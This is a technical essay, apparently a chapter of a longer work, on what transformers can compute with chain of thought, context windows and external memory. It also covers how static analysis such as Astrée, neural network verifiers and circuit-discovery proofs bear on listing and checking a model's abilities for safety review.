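A language model can add to its text but can't change what it has already written, so it can't keep the tape as a row of cells. Instead, each token can record one step. Consider a machine that adds 1 to the binary number 1011, starting at the right-hand end. While it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. When it finds a 0, it writes 1 and stops. Three tokens record the whole run:

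1. state "carry", write 0, move left
2. state "carry", write 0, move left
3. state "stop", write 1

The tape now contains 1100, although this number appears nowhere in the text. To work out the next step of a longer run, the model needs the current state, which is in the latest token, and the symbol under the tape head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the model can recover the symbol: it adds up all the moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent earlier step at which the head was there, and takes the symbol written then. If there was no such step, the cell still contains its original symbol.

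Attention computes averages rather than sums, so after i steps the model has the position x only in the form x/i. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this by forming the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scaling it to length 1. The scaling removes i, so position 3 gives the same vector after seven steps as after ten. For two positions q and k, the inner product of the vectors is

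(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 if q = k and is smaller otherwise, so hard attention, which uses only the highest scores, can find the steps with a matching position.

### How much the extra tokens add

The abilities a model gains by reading its own output depend on how many tokens it may write for an input of n tokens. The table gives the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collected in August 2026. All of them concern yes-or-no questions about inputs of any length.

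| Tokens written | Attention | Bits per number | What the model can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Softmax | Constant | Only what constant-depth circuits without majority gates can |
| About log n | Softmax | Grow with log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | Average hard | Grow with log n | Nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Any fixed power of n | Average hard | Grow with log n | Exactly what a computer can do in polynomial time |
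| Unlimited | Average hard | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Grow with the logarithm of the text length | Anything a Turing machine can |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds so little because a circuit can check every text the model could write with them. For an input of 1,000 tokens, the model can write about ten. If each is 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible texts. The circuit can check all of these in parallel, find the one the transformer would have written, and use the answer that follows from it. The depth this requires doesn't grow with the length of the input. With 1,000 written tokens, there are 2^1,000 possible texts, and the circuit would be far too large.

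A model that writes a linear number of tokens can track which of a few states a system is in after a long series of changes, because it can write down the new state after each change. With a quadratic number, it can work out whether there is a route from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. Merrill and Sabharwal proved these results for transformers with average hard attention and a slightly modified rescaling step between layers.

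They also caution that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. For a 10,000-token input, a quadratic number of steps means generating 100 million tokens, which would take more than eleven days at 100 tokens a second.

### Softmax, rounding and summaries

Real models use softmax attention, which spreads its weight over all positions, and they round their numbers. Both cause problems for the construction above. For positions 100 and 101, the inner product differs from 1 by only about five billionths. A 32-bit number can't record a difference from 1 that small, and many models use only 16 bits.

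*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search for the tape head by simulating a counter machine, which has no tape, only a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Such machines can compute whatever Turing machines can. A counter's value is the number of tokens in the text that raise it minus the number that lower it, and softmax attention is well suited to counting. The network needs some information about the distances between tokens, without which it can't even recognise palindromes, no matter how much it writes.

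Jiang and colleagues also prove that an idealised training procedure would find a network that is correct on inputs of every length, if its training examples are long enough. The proof doesn't give a length that works for every task, and real training differs from the idealised procedure.

However, the number of tokens in the counting construction grows exponentially with the running time of the simulated Turing machine, according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Their construction needs only a few tokens per step. It regularly writes out the position of the tape head in binary, so almost every number inside the network can be −1, 0 or 1 and rounding has little effect. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. But no single network works for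 all running times, because the depth and width have to grow with the logarithm of the longest run the network must handle.

Brösamle and Eckstein also study models that periodically write a summary containing the current tape, state and head position, then continue from the summary alone. The text such a model has to read grows with the memory the computation uses rather than the number of steps. For searches that try many possibilities in the same small amount of memory, this greatly reduces the text to be read.

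Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard Sudoku search algorithm that fills in a digit, continues, and goes back if it gets stuck. A six-layer model that wrote summaries learned the algorithm well, but a model of the same size without summaries did badly on long runs when it trained on puzzles that took up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved this problem, but using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers had almost no effect.

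A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest ones, which took between one and nine million tokens each. If mistakes occur independently, this implies less than one fatal mistake per ten million tokens. However, the model had learned only this one algorithm. Brösamle and Eckstein also stress that training may not find a transformer that can do a task, even when one has been proven to exist.

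### Stop or repeat

The results about Turing machines assume that the text can grow forever. A real model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, treat the contents of the window as the state of the system. When the window is full, the model deletes the oldest token to make room for each new one. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K, the number of states is

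T + T² + … + T^K

which is close to T^K for a large vocabulary.

Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Suppose the model writes 0 if the sum of the last three digits is even and 1 if it is odd. Starting from 100, the window goes through

100 → 001 → 011 → 110 → 100

and then repeats these four states forever. Like any machine with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that always picks the most probable token must eventually stop or repeat itself. It has to do so within about T^K steps.

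A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens has about 10^1,280,000 possible states. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 10^9,632 possible transitions between states, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text. Most states are nonsense, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only texts that make sense. It estimates their number at about T × b^(K − 1), where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window length and b is the number of plausible next words. Even if b were only 10, the 256,000-token window would have about 10^256,004 sensible texts.

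Some details of real systems change the number of possible states but not the conclusion. Software often stores activations from earlier passes to avoid recomputing them, and these may retain traces of deleted tokens. The state then includes the stored activations, which have finitely many possible values only because precision is finite. If the software picks tokens with a pseudorandom generator, the state also includes the generator's memory. Only truly random choices would let a model avoid an endless loop.

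Rounding alone forces some transformers to stop or repeat themselves, even without a limit on length. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, study networks that read the input with one stack of layers, write the output with another, and have no information about position. They prove that the output of such a network either stops or ends in a loop that contains each token at most once. After a while, the written text provides no new information, so the next token depends only on the latest one. The result doesn't cover most current language models, because they have information about position.

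A model with a limited context window has finitely many states, so questions about its outputs are decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to check.

### Memory outside the model

Software can remove the limit by giving the model external memory. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connects Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, to a table of names and values. In each cycle, the software fetches a prompt from the table, inserts stored values into it and sends it to the model. It then searches the output for instructions such as "set this value to 1" and updates the table.

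Schuurmans used this system to run a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. This one has 15 states and two symbols, and the model has to choose the right instructions for the current state and symbol. In the first state, for example, the machine moves right whichever symbol it finds, but changes to the second state only if the symbol is 0. One state ignores the symbol, so there are only 29 different prompts, and Schuurmans checked that the model answered all of them correctly. Since the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, these 29 tests prove that every run, however long, will be correct.

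The proof shows much less about the model than it may seem to, because it requires only 29 correct answers from the model, while the table stores all the data that grows during the computation. Even these answers took some effort to get. Schuurmans reports that the model's behaviour was "brittle", that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable results with instructions of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

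Later work replaced the table with the text itself. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) did this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) did it for a version of Meta's Llama 4. The model reads two symbols near the beginning of a long text, adds one or two at the end, and moves forward by one symbol. Because it can add two symbols while moving forward by only one, the text can grow without limit, although most of it is outside the model's context window at any time. A system of 1,857 such rules is universal, and the researchers found a prompt with which Llama 4 carried out every rule correctly.

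Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the test with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained two small additional networks to translate the symbols into inputs for the random network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, the random networks could also carry out all 1,857 rules. The researchers conclude that training makes a model easier to program but isn't what makes it universal.

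They also infer that when language models fail at tasks such as planning, the cause can't be an inherent limit on what they can compute. That may be right, but little about the models' abilities follows from it. A random network produces gibberish when asked ordinary questions, and nobody would list planning among its abilities just because someone could, with enough work, encode a planning program for it. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under some background conditions. If those conditions may include a complete program for the task, every universal system has every ability that a program can have.

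### Splitting up the work

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether the software around a model, which they call a harness, helps it combine the things it can already do. One of the several harnesses they tested, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document outside the context window. The model writes short programs that look at parts of the document and send those parts to fresh copies of the model, so each copy reads only a short text.

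The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on similar tasks 2 to 64 times longer. With the recursive harness, the model improved on the long tasks as it improved on the short ones. Without a harness, it improved on the short tasks but much less on the long ones.

On eight harder sets of tasks, a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, showed the larger effect. With the same weights, it averaged 30.5 without a harness and 46.1 with the recursive one. After training on about 9,500 examples of how to divide up tasks, it scored 58.5 in the same harness. The weaker model's average fell from 22.6 to 15.3 in the harness without extra training, so the harness helps only a model that can use it. The researchers also designed the training examples with these kinds of tasks in mind, so it is harder to tell how well the method would work on unfamiliar ones.

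Zhang and colleagues tested composition more directly in another experiment. They selected 87 tasks that the trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time, and joined them into 2,000 random chains of four. A model had to solve each task to receive the next and had two attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of chains that the models completed.

| Set-up | Qwen3.8-27B | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
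| Recursive harness | 19.3 | 55.2 |
| With a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a new copy | 12.4 | 47.2 |
| With training to do so | 9.9 | 77.5 |

If the tasks were as easy in a chain as on their own, RLM-27B would complete about 90% of the chains even with one attempt at each. That estimate may be slightly high, because the researchers chose tasks that this model had solved. It completed only 55%, and it mostly worked through all four tasks in one growing text. Training it to use the software to start afresh for each task recovered more than half of the difference. The hint made performance worse, and the same training didn't help the model that could not reliably solve the single tasks.

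### Which system a list would describe

A list of abilities could describe three different systems, and a different limit applies to each.

| System | Main limit | Questions about all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Fixed number of layers | Decidable for real models, but intractable in the worst case |
| A model with its context window | Finite number of states | Decidable in principle, by following each run until it stops or repeats |
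| A model with memory that can grow | The limits of any computer | Undecidable in general |

In the last row, the undecidable questions concern one fixed system with different contents in its memory, as they do for a network that runs any program in its prompt.

A feature dictionary describes the first of these systems, but people mostly use the second and third. The most useful list for a safety review would describe the model together with the memory and software its users have. It should include only tasks that this system does reliably when given only the task, not a program for doing it.

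A list of a model's abilities can become outdated without any change to the model. One of the eight task sets in the harness experiments requires searching a collection of about 456 million tokens. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0 on it without a harness and 64.8 with the recursive one. Someone who examined only the weights, or tested the model only within its own context window, could have left this ability off the list.

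## What software analysis achieves despite Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to the programming languages engineers use to write flight-control software. Even so, in November 2003 a static analyser called Astrée, which examines programs without running them, proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, producing a number too large to store, or reading past the end of an array.

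### What an analyser gives up

By Rice's theorem, no tool can accept every program, always finish, and always correctly tell whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property, so anyone who designs an analyser for such a property has to give up at least one of these three guarantees.

Some designers accept false alarms. A sound analysis never declares a faulty program free of errors, so the tool must report a possible error whenever it can't rule one out. Some of the errors it reports can never happen, so the analysis is not complete. Other designers accept missed errors and build tools that look only for the most likely mistakes. These tools are useful in everyday programming, but a clean report from one proves little. Some tools need an engineer to supply facts about the program, and some run forever on certain inputs.

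A tool can also be limited to certain programs. Astrée does not accept programs that use recursion or request more memory while they run, features that flight-control code can do without. The analysis problem is still undecidable for the remaining programs. According to École Normale Supérieure's project web page, *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the designers chose to report every possible error and accept occasional false alarms.

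### Tracking ranges

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. For each variable in a program, an abstract interpreter keeps a description, such as a range, that covers every value the variable could have. It works out how each line of the program changes that description. When it can't calculate a range exactly, it makes the range too wide rather than too narrow.

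Suppose x is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the program continues:

1. y = x + 5
2. z = 100 / y
3. d = y − x
4. w = 100 / d

After line 1, y is between 5 and 15. This range does not contain 0, so line 2 cannot divide by zero. This one calculation covers all eleven values of x, and it would take no longer for a trillion values.

For line 3, the analyser subtracts the largest x from the smallest y to get −5, and the smallest x from the largest y to get 15. The range from −5 to 15 contains 0, so the analyser reports a possible division by zero in line 4. This is a false alarm, because y is always x + 5, so d is always 5. The ranges for x and y are correct, but they don't record this relationship.

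To remove the alarm, the analyser has to track relations between variables as well as their ranges. Astrée can record limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Given y − x = 5, it computes that d is exactly 5. But 10,000 variables form about 50 million pairs, so Astrée tracks these limits only within small groups of variables. The choice between ranges and relations resembles the choice between describing a network's features separately and describing their joint effects.

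Loops need another technique. Suppose a program sets i to 0 and adds 1 as long as i is less than 1,000. At the start of the loop, the range of i is first 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on. Tracking every round would take a thousand steps here and would never finish for some loops. So when the upper limit keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity, which is called widening. It then analyses the loop once more. Since the program adds 1 only when i is below 1,000, the result is at most 1,000, and the analyser can reduce the range to 0 to 1,000. Widening ensures that the analysis finishes, but it can discard information that the analyser doesn't recover.

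### Astrée and the Airbus code

The A340 program had 132,000 lines of C. Astrée analysed it in 80 minutes on a desktop computer, with no false alarms. IEEE CSS (2019) reports that Astrée later analysed the A380's flight-control code in 14 hours, again with no false alarms. According to Cousot (2007), the A380's primary flight-control program had a million lines.

A general-purpose analyser would have done much worse. According to École Normale Supérieure, such tools typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would give 1,000 false alarms for a program with 100,000 operations, and an engineer would have to investigate each one. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) estimates that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would mean several person-years of work.

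Astrée's designers reduced the number of alarms by tailoring it to one family of programs. These programs read the sensors, calculate, send commands to the hardware, wait for the next clock tick, and repeat. A tool generates most of the code from control engineers' diagrams. The designers started with a program from this family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that all the alarms were false. They traced sample alarms to their causes, improved the analyser, and ran it again. One improvement often removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms.

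Digital filters show why knowledge of the field helped. A filter smooths a signal by combining new measurements with its own earlier outputs. In one of the project's examples, the new output includes 1.5 times the last output minus 0.7 times the one before. If we know only that both earlier outputs are between −1 and 1, these two terms could add up to anything between −2.2 and 2.2. The range would grow at every step, and the analyser would warn that the number might become too large to store. But the two outputs are related in a way that keeps them within limits. Blanchet and colleagues made Astrée describe such pairs with an ellipse instead of two separate ranges. Astrée then finds that the output always stays between −1,327.05 and 1,327.05.

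Control programs also have thousands of variables that are either true or false. One might record whether X is zero, so that the program can check it before dividing by X. An analyser that doesn't track this connection will raise a false alarm. But a thousand such variables have 2^1,000 combinations, too many to go through, so Astrée tracks only some of the connections.

*Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, by the Airbus engineers Souyris and Delmas, describes Astrée as far more precise than general-purpose tools on the programs it specialises in, but the engineers still had to eliminate a few remaining false alarms. Astrée needed major changes to handle other kinds of programs. *INS*, a report from the French research agency ANR, describes a separate prototype for aircraft software that runs several tasks side by side, and calls analysing such software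 much harder.

The absence of run-time errors is also a limited guarantee, because a program that turned the aircraft left whenever the pilot steered right could still have no such errors. Astrée can check further properties, but only if someone specifies them.

### Finding properties and checking them

Asking what a network can do calls for a tool that finds properties, whereas asking whether it can add two-digit numbers calls for one that checks a given property. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) compares these two kinds of tool mathematically.

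They start with a possibly infinite list of assertions, such as "every output is between 0 and 10". An analyser takes a program and returns an assertion from the list. A verifier takes a program and an assertion, and returns "true" or "don't know". Both must always finish. Rice's theorem limits both. If the assertions are about behaviour, neither tool can be sound and complete for all programs unless each assertion is true of every program or of none. For verifiers, the proof needs some mild conditions.

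The paper examines whether we can turn one kind of tool into the other without losing strength. We can always turn an analyser into a verifier. If the analyser finds that a program's outputs are between 2 and 7, we can confirm the assertion that they are between 0 and 10.

In the other direction, the answer depends on the list. If it is finite, we can run the verifier on every assertion and return the strongest one it confirms. This works if the verifier confirms at least one assertion about each program, every listed assertion that follows from one it has confirmed, and the conjunction of any two it has confirmed, if the list contains that conjunction.

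If the list is infinite, this can fail. One such list contains the assertion "this program stops on the input 0 within n steps" for every whole number n, and an always-true assertion that holds for every program. A verifier for this list is easy to build, since it only has to run the program for n steps. An equally strong analyser would have to return the exact number of steps for every program that stops, and the always-true assertion for every program that doesn't. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

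Cousot and colleagues conclude that no general method turns verifiers into equally strong analysers for any infinite list. This is slightly too broad, because their proof uses only the list about stopping times, and some infinite lists are exceptions. For example, if every assertion on a list is true of all programs, an analyser can always return the first one. The proof does show that there can be a verifier with no equally strong analyser.

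This doesn't rule out useful analysers for infinite lists. Astrée finds suitable ranges among infinitely many without help, although they are not always the narrowest. It then uses them to check a property that its designers chose in advance. In most successes of software analysis, the tool likewise discovers many facts while checking a property fixed beforehand.

If reviewers could write down a finite list of abilities, say a thousand, and had a good verifier for each, they could run every verifier and list the abilities that the verifiers confirmed. But the proof for finite lists ignores running time. At one group per second, checking all 31 million groups of five skills from the strict version of Skill-Mix would take almost a year.

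The assertions also limit what an analyser can discover. An analyser that works with ranges may return an unexpected range, but it can only return ranges. To discover an unexpected ability, a tool would need a language that can express that ability, even if nobody has thought to state it. Enumerative safety relied on the feature dictionary to provide such a language.

### Bounding the outputs of a network

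Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network with a fixed number of inputs and layers, but checking every case still takes too long. Like Astrée, neural network verifiers instead compute bounds that hold for many inputs at once. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that none of those inputs produces an unsafe output.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and one output:

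a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(−x)

output = a + b

We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each of the two neurons has a value between 0 and 1, so tracking ranges shows only that the output is between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which can't happen.

We can get a tighter maximum by using limits that depend on x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. When we add these limits, x cancels out and we get a maximum of 1. We could also split the problem by the sign of x. If x is positive, only the first neuron is on and the output is x, while if x is negative, only the second is on and the output is −x. Both outputs are at most 1. Modern verifiers combine these methods, calculating limits first and splitting only where the limits are too loose.

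The property researchers study most is adversarial robustness. For an image classifier, it means that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes the classifier's answer. A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on such tasks.

The standard test networks recognise things like handwritten digits, traffic signs and objects in small photographs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, on such networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say verification methods are improving quickly but remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

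### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

A verifier of this kind can work without information about what a network's neurons do. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues investigated whether understanding how a network works could make proofs about it shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

Suppose each input consists of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4 inputs, or about 17 million, so we can find the network's exact accuracy by running them all. With twenty numbers there would be about 10^36 inputs, which is too many to run. But if we know that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most, we can use 2,016 comparisons to check how much more attention it pays to each number than to each smaller one, then calculate how much the remaining numbers could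 affect the result.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. This gives interpretability researchers a way to measure how good an explanation is.

The main obstacle was the many small errors in the weights that had no visible structure. In practice such errors may largely cancel out, but a short proof that includes no information about them has to cover the case where they all push in the wrong direction. Similarly, the analyser in the first example had to allow for y being at its smallest when x was at its largest. One extra fact solved the problem there, but if the errors really have no structure, there may be no short fact to add.

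### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues used verifiers to check circuits, the groups of network parts that researchers think produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by setting everything outside it to a fixed value, such as zero, and checking whether it still gives nearly the same output as the whole network. They test only a sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on others.

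Hadad and colleagues joined the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so that they could cover a whole region of inputs. The verifier had to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any small change to the chosen images. A program started with the whole network, removed one part at a time, and left it out if the proof still succeeded. The table compares these circuits with ones found by the same procedure using samples instead of proofs. Sizes and times are averages.

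| Images | Circuit size, samples | Circuit size, proofs | Robustness of sampled circuits | Time, samples | Time, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

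The circuits found with proofs were 100% robust by construction and needed only about one to three more parts on average. In the digit network the parts are single neurons, and in the other networks they are filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. In these cases, much better guarantees required only slightly larger explanations, but finding the circuits took a long time, up to about 50 minutes each for networks that are tiny compared with a language model.

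The guarantees hold only for small changes to the chosen images. Hadad and colleagues also choose the behaviour in advance, so their method checks an explanation of that behaviour and doesn't discover new abilities.

### The smallest circuit

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but "small" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its parts are combined by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Three of the parts are:

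v₁ = x₂

v₂ = x₁

v₃ = x₁

Together, v₁, v₂ and v₃ output x₂, because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so all of them look necessary. But if we remove both v₂ and v₃, the output is still x₂. Testing parts one at a time can therefore suggest that a circuit is as small as possible when it isn't, even if every test is exact.

A more modest goal is a circuit that gives the right output and contains at least one part it needs. We can find one by removing the parts in a fixed order. The whole network works and, for any behaviour worth explaining, an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a part must break it. We can find such a point by binary search, which takes only about 20 tests for a network with a million parts. However, the circuit may also contain many useless parts.

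This method comes from Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, who studied the complexity of circuit discovery in 2025. They also showed that many versions of the problem are intractable even for ordinary feed-forward networks, and that accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

Explaining a single decision had already proved hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal whose software rejects an article. The author might want to know the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, or which facts about the article were enough to guarantee rejection. The table shows how hard such questions are for three kinds of model with only yes-or-no inputs. The binary decision diagrams used here are a more general kind of decision tree.

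| Question | Binary decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Are some k inputs enough to guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to acceptance? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

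Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with one search inside another. Here, the outer search is for a suitable set of k inputs. For each candidate set, the inner search is for values of the other inputs that would change the decision. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Researchers believe that both classes are harder than NP.

These results concern the worst case, and Hadad and colleagues sometimes found the smallest circuit in practice. They searched for small groups of parts from which every circuit needs at least one, and then for the smallest circuit that includes a part from each group. The second step is NP-complete, but existing programs often solve it quickly. The results of Adolfi and colleagues mean that nobody should expect this method to work for every network, but they don't show how often it will work for trained language models.

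### Designs that are easier to analyse

A hard question may become easy when someone can inspect the model's structure. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies a decision tree that recognises digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to determine every answer, but it takes 15 to do so for all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible images. Simas found this without running every image. All images that follow the same path through the tree get the same answer, so it was enough to compare the sets of images for each path. For models in general, deciding whether one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that an NP problem has no solution.

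Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) try something similar for transformers in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, using C-RASP, the small language for counting tokens. One of their programs checks whether brackets match. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position in the text, and accepts the text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals at the end are equal.

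No tool can answer every question about C-RASP programs, because it is undecidable whether such a program accepts any text at all. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for control software, and check them with the tool Kind2. Given two programs, Kind2 can prove that they accept exactly the same texts, of any length, or find a text on which they differ. The flight-control code that Blanchet and colleagues analysed also came from diagrams that they describe as equivalent to programs in languages like Lustre.

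The researchers used this to simplify programs. A search proposed a simpler version, Kind2 looked for a text on which the two versions differed, and the search used any such text as a new example. With a limit of 300 seconds, they succeeded on 15 of 18 tasks, and the proofs for each task took 10 to 91 seconds in total. In a second experiment, they gave the search some examples and a program that defined which texts its result was allowed to accept. The search succeeded on 11 of the 18 tasks.

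Jiang and colleagues found these programs by searching directly for ones that fit the examples. They did not extract them from trained transformers, and they know of no method for extracting C-RASP programs that way. The guarantees therefore apply to a program that can replace a transformer on a simple task, not to existing transformers. C-RASP also can't express some easy tasks, such as checking whether a text contains an even number of a's.

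Airbus code is easy to analyse partly because it avoids recursion and dynamic memory allocation, and because a tool generates it in a regular form. AI developers could likewise choose designs that are easier to analyse, sacrificing some performance. It is unknown how much performance they would have to sacrifice for a system as useful as a current language model.

### Abilities without a specification

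The more basic difficulty is that someone has to state what a proof should prove. Astrée's designers avoided most of this work because the rules of C already define run-time errors. Proofs of adversarial robustness avoid it too, since they only compare the answers a network gives for similar images. Hadad and colleagues compare a circuit with the network it came from. None of these properties requires a description of what a digit looks like.

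Some abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers, are just as easy to specify. But nobody has a formal definition of success for explaining a joke, persuading a voter or planning a cyberattack. Another model could score the outputs, but a proof would then cover only those scores.

Even "similar inputs" is hard to define for text. A small change to every pixel rarely changes what a picture shows, but adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jiang and colleagues mention counting changed symbols as one possible measure, and say the right definition of robustness for text is still an open problem.

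Networks also lack the parts that make software easier to check. When Astrée raises an alarm, it points to a line of code, and an engineer can trace its variables to their sources. A verifier's loose bound on a language model's output may come from millions of weights. A feature dictionary would help only if its entries had fairly predictable effects.

Finally, Astrée's designers could start from a program that had been in service for ten years and treat every alarm as a fault in the analyser. No language model has a comparable record. If an analyser reported that a model might help someone build a weapon, its designers would often not know whether to fix the analyser or the model.
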